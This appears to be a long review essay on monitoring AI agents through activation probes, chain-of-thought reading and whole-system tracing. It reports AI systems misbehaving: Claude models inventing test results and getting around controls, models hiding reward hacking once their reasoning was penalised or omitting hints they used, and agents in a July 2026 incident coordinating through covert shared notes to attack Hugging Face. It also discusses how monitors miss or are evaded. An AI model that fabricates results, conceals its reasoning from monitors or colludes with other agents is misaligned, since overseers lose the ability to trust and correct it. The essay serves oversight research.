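The tool-need probes found a real signal, since about half the steps needed a tool and guessing would have scored about 51%. The risk scores are much less impressive than they look because most tool steps were low risk (876 of 987 in the GPT-OSS test and 870 of 1,004 in the Gemma test). The probes that read sparse features got only 15 and 19 more steps right, respectively, than a monitor that always answered "low risk".

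Accuracy is a poor measure here, however, because an overseer cares most about the rare dangerous steps. The same probes caught 49 of 69 high-risk steps for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma, while a monitor that always answered "low" would have caught none. The probes identified a smaller share of medium-risk steps, 24 of 42 for GPT-OSS and 21 of 45 for Gemma.

Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that the plain probes predict better, but they keep the sparse features because an auditor can inspect them. An auditor may not learn much from the features for tool need. The strongest had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", so the probe may partly have been detecting topics that tend to come with tool calls. The risk features for Gemma made more sense, with several about passwords and logging in.

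In an ablation test, Tatsat and Shater set the most important features to zero and ran the tool-need probe again on ten steps per model. For GPT-OSS, removing ten features reversed four of the ten decisions and moved the probability by 0.43 on average. For Gemma, removing 200 features reversed one decision and moved the probability by 0.15. Removing random features did almost nothing. The test shows which features the probe relies on, but not that they control what the model does, because the model's own computation was left unchanged. Tatsat and Shater leave testing for that control to future work.

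The study's most practically useful result comes from letting GPT-OSS act on unseen records. The model failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about 258 of those 343 omissions. But the probe also raised 225 false alerts on steps that needed no tool, so someone who acted on every warning would probably be interrupted needlessly almost as often as for a real omission.

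For a test of transfer, Tatsat and Shater applied the probes without retraining to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, another set of tool-use tasks. The sparse-feature probes agreed with the correct answer about tool need on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. These figures sound good, but the published error rates allow a check. GPT-OSS missed 10.8% of needed calls, made a call on 56.3% of the steps that needed none and acted correctly on 83.6% of all steps. If a share q of the steps needed a tool, then

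0.108q + 0.563(1 − q) = 1 − 0.836

which gives q ≈ 0.88. Gemma's error rates give the same answer. A monitor that always said "tool needed" would therefore have scored about 88%, as well as the GPT-OSS probe and ten points better than the Gemma one. Plain probes did not beat it either. The risk probes agreed with the assigned levels on less than half the steps, and in one trading task the GPT-OSS probe rated looking up account information as high risk. The tools and the way of assigning risk had both changed, so some decline was to be expected, but the results give little reason to trust these probes on unfamiliar work without retraining.

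Other findings are more favourable. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that probes on middle layers could detect kinds of tool-calling error that were not in their training data. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found, as Tatsat and Shater did, that a probe can detect that a tool is needed even when the agent doesn't call one. Writing the start of the model's reply to match the probe's prediction balanced accuracy and efficiency better than asking the model to reason first.

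Tatsat and Shater leave memory and planning out of their study. Their probes read contexts that included the conversation so far, but the researchers did not test whether a probe could detect a stale note, a planted note or a plan carried over from an earlier session. The argument that every note must pass through the activations is a reason to think such detection is possible, but their experiments provide no evidence either way.

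### From a score to an alarm

A probe produces a score, and an overseer has to decide how high it must be to stop the agent. Gao tested such a threshold with an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. The agent worked through tasks in which a tool result contained an injected instruction, and a probe read the agent's activations just afterwards to predict whether it would obey. Given one run in which the agent obeyed and one in which it did not, one probe scored the first higher about 92% of the time. Gao then used separate cases to set an alarm threshold intended to limit false alarms to at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed at least once in ten attempts.

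Another probe, with a 10% allowance, detected 53% of those cases but raised false alarms in 18.7%. A monitor that used only text did about as well. The activations were more useful on the simpler task of recognising high-stakes requests, where adding them to a text monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% at the 5% allowance. Gao's agent experiment shows that a good ranking score is not enough to justify using an activation monitor as an alarm. It covers only one small model and one type of attack, so it doesn't show that these monitors fail on agents in general.

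Long tasks make false alarms worse. If a monitor wrongly objects to a harmless step with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% after ten steps and 64% after twenty. An agent that works overnight may take hundreds of steps. Its overseers must either accept many interruptions or raise the monitor's threshold and miss more real cases.

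### Google DeepMind's assessment

Some interpretability researchers share the doubts about agents. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up its aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It said that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters, which involves large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought. One reason is that an agent's behaviour emerges from many rounds of random word choice, conversation and tool calls, so explaining a single pass through the network explains only a small part of it. Networks also partly compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes it harder to find out what that component did.

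The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It predicted that probes using their features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but recommends trying simpler methods first, including probes, steering and reading the chain of thought. In the Sonnet 4.5 tests, the best steering direction came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it.

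The more modest claim that a probe can be a useful alarm still stands. Henry quotes Neel Nanda, a member of the team, who argues that interpretability adds value as one layer of defence if its mistakes differ from those of the other layers. In a companion post, the team proposes using interpretability to find out why a model took a harmful action. Anthropic has since done something similar in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models.

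### What system cards report

In 2026, Anthropic made analysis of its models' internals a regular part of the safety assessments in its system cards. The Claude Opus 4.6 card, released in February, described suppressing internal signs that the model suspected it was being tested, including in tests of agent misbehavior. In April, the Claude Mythos Preview card added large-scale monitoring of the model's activations on training transcripts. *White-Box Interpretability*, which summarizes that card's methods, lists features with labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4a*, another summary, reports that features for rule-breaking and concealment were active while the model did forbidden things, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of this. In June, the Claude Mythos 5 card reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of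 a user's goals, and that interpretability indicated it was aware of crossing a line.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a newer method, the natural language autoencoder, which takes the activations at one token and describes them in ordinary English. A version of Claude used this tool to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written. In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that in its runs the new version "wins decisively", although it could not run code in that session. The tool's description of the activations at those words was that the model "never actually ran it".

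Other findings concern agents directly. In some transcripts, the model took a consequential action the user had not requested, while its activations represented the user as having approved it. In others, it reasoned at length about whether to do something harmful, although the internal readings suggested it had already decided. It sometimes got around a control and called this routine, while its activations represented it as against the rules. Anthropic concluded that these patterns resembled those in earlier models and did not indicate significant misalignment.

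Such readings can help show whether a false statement was a mistake or something closer to a lie, which is often unclear from behaviour alone. The case for using them to catch misbehaviour is weaker. Anthropic had already found most of the transcripts through behavioural monitoring, and anyone who knew that the coding session had no way to run code could have spotted the invented result. The activations also came from an early version of the model, and the card does not report how often each pattern occurred. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of Google DeepMind's approach, adds that the part of the tool that writes the descriptions can hallucinate. Investigators therefore need other evidence, such as they had in the coding session, before they rely on a description.

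### Notes still in the store

Suppose someone plants a false instruction in March in a memory store that an agent shares with three others, and the agent first retrieves it in June. The instruction produces no activations in the agent's model until then, so a monitor inside the model cannot find it or warn that the other agents may retrieve it too.

A defender of activation monitoring can reply that the note has not yet affected any choice, and that when it does enter the context, the monitor can stop the agent before it acts. If an agent wrote the note, a monitor could also have read that agent's activations at the time. This is a good answer if the monitor detects the danger after the note is retrieved and before the agent acts. To remove dangerous notes before they are retrieved, an overseer has to inspect the memory store itself.

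The reply is weaker when the agent fails to retrieve a note it needs, as Khan and Lipizzi's agents did. If the missing note is a warning about a customer's account, the model computes the same thing as if nobody had written it, so its activations cannot show that the warning existed, though they might show uncertainty.

### Work done inside tools

An agent might write a short program that sends refunds to 4,000 customers. Once the model has made that one decision, the program makes the payments without running the model, so they involve no activations. If the payment service has changed its currency setting, every refund could be wrong even though the model worked perfectly.

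The defender's two replies are fair when the model wrote the code and its mistake was one of judgement. The model had to understand the program to write it, so a probe for dangerous actions could flag the program before it runs. The results also return to the context, where the model may detect a problem. Neither reply covers a fault in someone else's software that the model has no evidence of. The original argument was about influences on the model's choice, but a tool can cause harm after the choice without having influenced it. The payment service would need its own checks, such as a limit on the total amount.

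### Plans made of harmless steps

An agent might copy a customer list into a temporary folder on Monday, compress the folder on Tuesday and upload it to an outside address on Wednesday as part of a backup. Each step is ordinary office work, so a probe that judges steps separately could give all three a low score.

The defender can argue that a single model pursuing a plan has to represent the plan whenever it affects what the model does. By Wednesday, the model must have either read the purpose in its context, perhaps from a scratchpad, or worked it out again. An honest backup and a theft might then look identical from outside but differ in the activations. Internal monitoring may be most useful in such cases. *Doomed from the Start* provides some support, since its probes could predict early in a run that it would fail. But no one has shown that a probe for ordinary failure would also detect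 a theft carried out gradually.

In other cases, such as the online shop's pricing fault, no model has a plan. Even a monitor that read every activation on all three days would have found no intention to skip necessary tests, because there wasn't one. Harm can also arise from the combined actions of several agents, each of which has only part of the information. The defender can propose combining readings across steps and agents, but the monitor then needs a record of which steps belong together, and it will raise more false alarms as it watches more steps.

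### The origin of a note

The argument is weakest on the question of where a note came from. Gao's proof generalises the earlier example of two shops with the same line in their memory stores. Let Y be the true author of a note, A the model's activations, and O the context in which the note appears. Since I(Y; A | O) = 0, the activations contain no information about the author beyond what is already in the text, so a better probe would not help.

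The defender has two replies. The first is that a forged note often contains signs of forgery, such as an instruction that fits badly with the rest of the file, and the model's activations may reveal these more clearly than a simple text filter would. This applies only to clumsy forgeries, because a perfect copy of a developer's note contains no such signs. The second is that the harness could put the note's origin in the context. If it added "written by the developer on Tuesday, shortened by the clean-up job on Thursday" to the line, the two shops' activations would differ, and a monitor could check whether the model took the label into account.

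This would work, but only because something outside the model had tracked the note's history. The label would also have to come from software that neither the agent nor outsiders can edit. Otherwise, anyone who could forge the note could also forge the label.

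## The case for reading the agent's written reasoning

Activation monitoring requires access to the running model and a way to interpret thousands of numbers. An agent's chain of thought is usually in ordinary language, so an overseer with access to it can read it. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a program, usually another language model, reads the agent's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The harness can then block the action, substitute a safer one or send the case to a person.

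*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for this method. Its authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the paper's examples, models described their own misbehaviour as it happened. One wrote "Let's hack", and another wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor that saw only the transfer might have taken it for an ordinary payment.

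Developers train a model's final replies to look helpful and harmless, which gives people a reason to distrust them. Reasoning models also learn to write a long chain of thought before acting, but developers mostly reward the final result and leave the reasoning alone. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to activations because training shapes both only through their contribution to a good result. Both may therefore contain things that training discourages in the reply.

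### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect the chain of thought to be informative. The first, necessity, is that on hard enough tasks the model cannot do the work without writing out its reasoning. The second, propensity, is that the model tends to write out its reasoning even when it could manage without doing so.

The argument from necessity starts from the fact that a transformer can perform only a limited number of dependent steps before it has to write something down. Applied to oversight, it needs four premises:

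1. The harmful act requires a long series of dependent steps.
2. The model cannot perform that many steps without writing.
3. People, or another model, can understand what it writes.
4. What it writes includes the part that would reveal the harm.

Korbak and colleagues consider the first premise likely for many of the most severe risks, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to an outside computer, because these require planning. They acknowledge that other dangerous actions may need little reasoning, especially as people trust agents with more important work. The third premise rests on experience. Models tend to use words in their usual senses because they learn from human writing, but the mathematics of transformers doesn't guarantee this. The fourth premise is the weakest, because a model that has to write down a long calculation may still settle on its purpose in a few internal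 steps, leaving written reasoning that looks innocent.

The argument from propensity needs none of these premises, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If a model usually mentions its reasons, a monitor will catch some misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed, but a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Either ground can fail while the other holds. A more capable model might need fewer written steps but still write out its reasoning from habit, and monitoring would then keep working for as long as the habit lasted. A different training method might make a model less likely to reveal its motives in writing, even if it still could not do hard tasks without writing. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of chain-of-thought monitoring so far comes from each. If most of it comes from habit, a good record with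 one model is weak evidence that monitoring will work on the next.

### When the text is part of the reasoning

The extended mind debate offers a way to think about this difference. Otto looks up the museum's address in his notebook and walks there, so the notebook is part of how he finds the museum. Suppose that Inga walks there from memory and writes in her diary that evening that she went to 53rd Street. The diary may be accurate, but it only reports the walk, and she would have taken the same route if someone had altered or burned it.

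If later steps depend on an agent's written chain of thought, the text is part of the reasoning, at least in the sense that matters for explaining the result. Otherwise, it is only a report, which may be true, incomplete or invented.

A model may also fall between these two cases, using its written steps when they are there even though it could do without them, like Inga when she looks in a notebook for an address she could have remembered.

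Researchers can tell these cases apart by deleting, shortening or altering the text and seeing whether the answer changes. All the numbers in the following example are invented. A model answers 100 questions of each of three types, and researchers save its written reasoning. They have it answer again, once from the same text, once with the text deleted and once with a correct value partway through changed to a wrong one.

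| Answers that change, out of 100 | Cup problem with 300 swaps | Converting a price | Naming a capital city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Text deleted | 78 | 4 | 0 |
| One value altered | 90 | 65 | 1 |

The row for the same text is a control, needed because models pick words partly at random. Let C be the share of answers that change. The effect of altering the text is then

D = C(altered) − C(same)

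This gives 88 percentage points for the cup problem, 64 for the price conversion and 1 for the capital city.

Without its written steps, the model does about as badly on the cup problem as if it were guessing among five cups, so it needs them. It can name the capital city whatever the text contains, so there the text is only a report. On the price conversion, the model can manage without its steps but relies on them when it has them. Someone who only deleted the text would have concluded that the steps didn't matter there, because deletion only tests whether the model needs the text. Altering the text tests whether the model uses it.

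Cutting the reasoning off early helps to show when the model settled on its answer. If the model gives the same answer after the first tenth of its reasoning as after all of it, the rest probably had little effect on the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests of this kind on Claude models. They cut chains of reasoning short, inserted mistakes and reworded explanations while keeping the meaning. Rewording tests whether people can understand what the model writes. If a faithful paraphrase changes the answer, the model was using something in the text other than its ordinary meaning. Lanham and colleagues found that how much the text affected the answer varied greatly from task to task, so a result for price conversions would be a poor guide to how the same model writes software.

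The answer can stay the same even when the model has read the text, because the model may have noticed the false value and corrected it. If the answer does change, that shows only that what the model wrote affected it. Researchers need a different test to find out whether something the model left out affected it too.

### Hints that models use without mentioning

That test puts a known influence into the question and checks whether the model mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with multiple-choice questions from two standard sets, MMLU and GPQA, the second of which contains graduate-level science. They asked each question with and without a hint pointing to one option. There were six types of hint, including an opinion attributed to someone else, a visual pattern that marked the answer and grading code that gave it away. When a hint changed the model's answer,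 they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. The rate they reported is, in essence,

F = (chains that acknowledge the hint) / (answers that switched because of the hint)

F is the share of answers changed by a hint for which the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a hint changes 80 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 20 of them, F is 25%. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% overall and DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so lack of space was not the reason for the omission. In a further experiment, models that had learned in training to exploit such hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

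Young repeated the hint test in March 2026 on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six types, for 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%) and hints that encouraged agreement with someone (53.9%).

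These rates are mostly much higher than those Chen and colleagues found. DeepSeek-R1, the only model in both studies, scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one. This may be partly because researchers differ over what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. That is only about a third of the gap for DeepSeek-R1, so other differences between the studies probably matter too. Neither score should be read as a fixed property of the model.

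Definitions also differ between studies. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which tests commercial models on medical questions, counts the share of all explanations that mention the hint, whether or not it changed the answer. A model that mentioned every hint but never changed its answer because of one would score 100% on that measure. It could not be scored on Chen's, which counts only cases where the hint changed the answer.

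For oversight, the main limitation is that these tests measure a model's propensity to write down its reasoning, not its need to. Choosing the option that a hint points to takes almost no reasoning, so the model doesn't need to write about it. Korbak and colleagues made this criticism of faithfulness tests in general, adding that most use simple question answering. A rate of 25% is a good reason not to rely on a model to be open about easy decisions, but it is little evidence about whether a model could plan a complicated theft without writing down the plan.

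Whether a hint is harmful may also affect how often a model acknowledges it. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The experiment covered only one model solving puzzles, but if agents behaved the same way at work, a monitor would do better on harmful cases, which matter most, than the average acknowledgment rate suggests.

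A monitor may also get more than one chance to catch an influence on the agent, just as it gets more chances to raise a false alarm on a long task. If an agent has a 25% chance of mentioning the influence at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in ten steps is 94%. But the steps are probably not independent, since whatever led the model to omit the influence at one step will often still be present at the next. The real figure could be anywhere from 25% to 94%.

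An overseer who reads only an agent's final answers will miss most of what its reasoning contains. In Young's study, a keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer, but they may leave it out just because answers are short and nobody asked for a list of influences. A company using Codex sees only a summary of the reasoning, which is only slightly better than seeing the answers alone.

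Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend that developers show everyone the full text of the reasoning. Users who read it could report problems, but making it public might push developers to train the reasoning to look respectable, which would make it less informative.

### Solving problems without written steps

The argument from necessity depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which researchers can measure. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for such measurements, because a developer who relies on the written reasoning has to show that the model could not cause a catastrophe without it.

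In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a measure of how well models solve mathematics problems without writing any working. Its researchers rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the hardest problems any previously tested model could solve would take about 6 minutes.

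This is a large jump, but minutes of student time only estimate a problem's difficulty. They can't be converted into a number of internal steps, because a model may recognise a pattern where a student has to calculate. The measure may also not carry over from mathematical problems to planning or writing software. Many agent tasks would take a person days rather than 40 minutes, so agents still have a great deal to write down.

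However, the harmful part of a long task can be short. The online shop's agent may need pages of text to change the code that converts prices, but it can decide to skip the tests with very little thought. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning doesn't need to write about that decision, so a monitor can't rely on seeing it.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that as models get better at predicting text, which is the basic aim of their initial training, they also get better at reasoning without writing it down. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Both are ordinary ways of improving a model, and OpenAI expects them to make the chain of thought harder to use for monitoring.

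A more drastic change would be latent reasoning, in which models carry internal numerical values from one step to the next without turning them into words. Such a model could have a long working memory that nobody can read. *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier report from the UK AI Security Institute, records that experts disagree about whether these designs will become dominant. If they do, the argument from necessity will no longer apply, and monitors will have only the model's habits to rely on.

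GPT-6 Astra also writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did. According to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI says that this was unintentional and denies that the model thinks in a hidden layer. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper with Korbak that asked developers to report on this. OpenAI did so in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has a chapter on monitorability that includes an outside evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. Publishing the measurements lets customers and regulators see how far the chain of thought can still be trusted, but it does not recover the reasoning that the model no longer writes out.

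### A penalty on written reasoning

Propensity depends on training, and training can damage it by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes this happening in a small training run that was not used for any released model. The run was meant to penalise reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly, but the penalty mistakenly took the model's written reasoning into account too.

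A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes results in which open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often terms related to hacking appeared, fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

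If the 26% rise is in the number of shortcuts taken, which Google's wording does not quite establish, there would be 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number taken silently would rise from about 11 to 46, while the number the model mentioned would fall only from about 89 to 80. A monitor reading the chain of thought could still have found most of the shortcuts, but it would have missed about four times as many as before. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

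*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues had warned about this risk and about less direct pressure. For example, if developers use the chain of thought to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, the resulting models may be those whose reasoning revealed the least. But Korbak and colleagues do not want developers to promise never to train on written reasoning, because some such training might make models reason more safely. Google's result does not rule this out, because it concerns one small run with a penalty that nobody had designed for that purpose.

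Another part of propensity is whether a model can control what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were bad at this, which was reassuring for anyone who relies on reading the reasoning. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can both increase this control. Cheng adds that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro already had unusually high control, which nobody knew when the model came out because the test did not yet exist.

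In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. Reading an agent's written reasoning is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and often reveals what actions alone do not. But developers now need to test each new model before relying on that reasoning.

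### What a faithful chain of thought leaves out

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring a chain of thought's legibility, or how easily a reader can follow it, and its coverage, or how much of the reasoning behind the answer it contains. Even if none of the problems above arose and an agent wrote down everything that influenced its decision, the chain could score perfectly on both measures and still leave out the cause of a failure.

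Even a faithful chain of thought can describe only how the model used its weights and context, not how the harness chose that context or what happened inside a tool before it returned a result.

Suppose the shop's agent asks a currency tool to convert a supplier's price, gets back 1,240 and writes, "The converted price is 1,240, so I will update the listing." This is a complete and honest account of the agent's reasoning, but if the tool used last month's exchange rate, the price is wrong and nothing in the text shows it. Altering the text would confirm that the agent relied on the number, but not that the number was right.

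Memory stores create a similar gap in the written reasoning. The agent can write about the notes it retrieved, but not about one its search missed, such as a note that a supplier's prices already include tax. A reader would see careful reasoning from true statements, with no sign that a note was missing.

Some of the missing reasoning is written down elsewhere. When an agent gives part of its work to a second agent, it usually gets back only a result, and the second agent's reasoning stays in a separate transcript. The clean-up job that shortened the shop's note on Thursday may have been a model with its own chain of thought, which perhaps included a sensible reason for the change, but someone reading the main agent's reasoning on Monday wouldn't see it.

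A supporter of chain-of-thought monitoring can answer that the monitor may read more than the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues allow it to use other relevant information, and UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability in terms of an AI system's actions, outputs and other available evidence. With the tool's logs and the full store, a monitor might well catch the old exchange rate or the missed note. But someone must have kept those records and linked them to the right step. With the shortened note, an overseer reading Monday's transcript would have no reason to open Thursday's.

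## The case for overseeing the whole system

Activation monitoring and chain-of-thought monitoring both examine a model while it works. Neither would have exposed the fault at the online shop, because the deadline disappeared from the note between two sessions and the model behaved reasonably in both. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that this problem is general, and that an overseer can explain every part of an agent well and still not know why it failed.

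Zhu and colleagues review existing work and make an argument, without experiments of their own. They accept that methods such as sparse autoencoders work well on single components. They focus mainly on systems where several agents divide up a job, but most of their reasoning also applies to one agent with tools and a memory store.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), another review, offers a definition of the whole system:

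S = (M, H, E, U)

Here M is the model, H is the harness (including the memory store), E is the environment the agent acts in, and U is the person or institution that gives it authority. A success rate reported for "the model" usually depends on all four. If a developer changes which commands the agent can use or the format of its feedback, the results can change even though the weights stay the same.

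### Why separate explanations are hard to combine

Zhu and colleagues imagine an investigator with three kinds of evidence about a failure. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected how a model read it, attention weights show how strongly the model drew on each token, and an execution log lists the agent's tool calls. The investigator wants to know whether the agent looked at the wrong part of the image or chose the wrong tool, but pixel scores and log entries have no common unit.

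This is a difficulty, but people often reason well from different kinds of evidence. A doctor can ask which illness would explain both an X-ray and a blood test without converting one into the other. An investigator can likewise ask which fault would explain all her records, as long as she knows which records concern the same step. Boman's test also gives her a common unit, the change in the error rate. She can correct the reading of the image in one set of runs and the choice of tool in another, then compare how far each correction lowers the error rate.

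An error is harder to trace when the failure it causes appears several steps later. Zhu and colleagues describe an error at step t that limits the model's reasoning at t + 2, affects its choice of tool at t + 4 and causes a visible failure at t + 7. Suppose that at step 1 an agent misreads the £1,800 total on a scanned invoice as £1,300. At step 3 it concludes that the invoice is below £1,500, the limit above which a manager must approve it. At step 5 it therefore chooses the automatic payment tool, and at step 8 the supplier rejects the payment as too small. An accurate explanation of step 5 would be that the total in the context was below the limit, but to find out why that total was wrong, the investigator has to go back to step 1 and look at the scan.

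Busy services also run many agents at once, and one can affect another. If one agent floods a shared search service with requests, another agent's search may time out, and it may then answer without the page it needed. Its activations might show that it lacked the information, but not that another user's agent was the cause. Zhu and colleagues call untangling thousands of such cases intractable, which seems too strong. Web companies have long given each request an identifier that follows it from one program to the next, and agent developers can do the same. Identifiers only separate the runs, so an investigator would also need the search service's records to learn that one run had slowed another.

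People may also choose badly among partial explanations. Zhu and colleagues cite research by Tessa Han and others, which found that laypeople trusted an explanation more when it accurately represented the model, while experts trusted it more when it matched what they already knew. An expert with several partial explanations may therefore choose the one that fits her expectations.

### Why SHAP breaks down on an agent

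Zhu and colleagues' most specific argument concerns SHAP, a widely used method for explaining a model's predictions. SHAP treats the inputs as members of a team and gives each a share of the result. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, S is a subset of them, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. The sum covers every subset that leaves out i. The result is the average amount that input i adds, over all the orders in which the inputs could join the team.

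Suppose a program estimates the monthly rent of a flat from its size and location. It estimates £1,000 with neither input, £1,300 with size alone, £1,200 with location alone and £1,600 with both. Adding size raises the estimate by £300 if size is added first and by £400 if it is added second, so its share is the average, £350. The share for location is £250, and the two shares add up to the full £600 increase. This method works because the program can still produce an estimate when an input is missing, for example by assuming a flat of typical size.

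An agent usually can't run if any of its main parts is missing. Suppose the invoice agent has four parts (a model, a harness, a scanner and a payment tool) and needs them all to pay an invoice. Then v is 1 for the full set and 0 for the other 15 subsets. When the parts are added one at a time, the last one seems to turn failure into success. Each part is last in a quarter of the possible orders, so each gets a share of 1/4. Every agent with four indispensable parts would get the same scores, so we can't learn anything about a particular agent from them. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, most of the subsets are undefined or trivially unsuccessful, and the parts' contributions multiply instead of adding up.

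They are right about removing whole parts, but an investigator can instead replace a part with a different version. At the online shop, she could restore the deadline in the note, make the tests compulsory, or do both. Suppose the agent skips the tests in 90% of runs with neither change, in 5% with only the deadline restored, and in none when the tests are compulsory, whether or not the deadline is restored. All four combinations now have a result. The same formula credits 42.5 percentage points of the improvement to restoring the deadline and 47.5 to making the tests compulsory.

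This version of the method has practical limits. Ten changes would give 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 100 times would take more than 100,000 runs. The investigator also has to think of the right changes to test. She would not try restoring the deadline unless she had learned that the note used to have one.

### Reasoning that people can read and edit

Looking outside the model also has advantages. When an agent writes its plan in a file, an overseer can search the file, compare it with last week's version and keep it for years.

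Activations are much harder to keep. Henry, who favours activation monitoring, says that it isn't feasible to record everything a model computes. For example, a model with 60 layers and 8,000 values per layer would produce 480,000 values for every token, which take up about a megabyte at two bytes each. A run of 100,000 tokens would produce about 96 gigabytes of activations, while the text would fit in half a megabyte.

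An overseer can also edit written reasoning to test whether the agent depends on it. Van Duijn and colleagues consider this kind of intervention the strongest evidence for claims about a model's cognition, and they illustrate it with a story from psychology. A boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. To test whether a model tracks Maxi's belief, researchers can look for the pattern of activations that encodes it, change it from blue to green, and see whether the model now says he will look in the green cupboard. If an agent had written "Maxi thinks it is in the blue cupboard" in its notes, anyone could run the same test by changing "blue" to "green" and rerunning the agent.

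Van Duijn and colleagues also summarise the evidence on five possible cognitive capacities of language models, such as understanding language and understanding other minds. They list no studies that tested any of the five in agents by intervening on a model's internals. Such research requires access to the weights, so most of it covers small models and narrow tasks. The summary does not cover probes built for oversight, such as Tatsat and Shater's. Still, it suggests that testing an agent's reasoning today will often be easier through the agent's files than through the model's internals.

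The advantage applies only to reasoning that the agent has written down and uses. Long or cryptic notes can also be very hard to read, as investigators found in the summer of 2026.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were working on separate tasks, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but they left each other notes on a shared service. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's own report confirms that agents in separate runs communicated this way. It adds that in some cases during training, agents had left notes in shared places, often as external memory, and that other agents sometimes found the notes and inferred that they were not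 alone.

No single run contained the whole plan. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and much more of its budget left. The second agent then sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 runs that METR sampled at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to the second agent. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because they wanted to give the others the results. An overseer reading one of those runs might learn that the agent wanted to help, but would have to read other runs to find out what the help was for.

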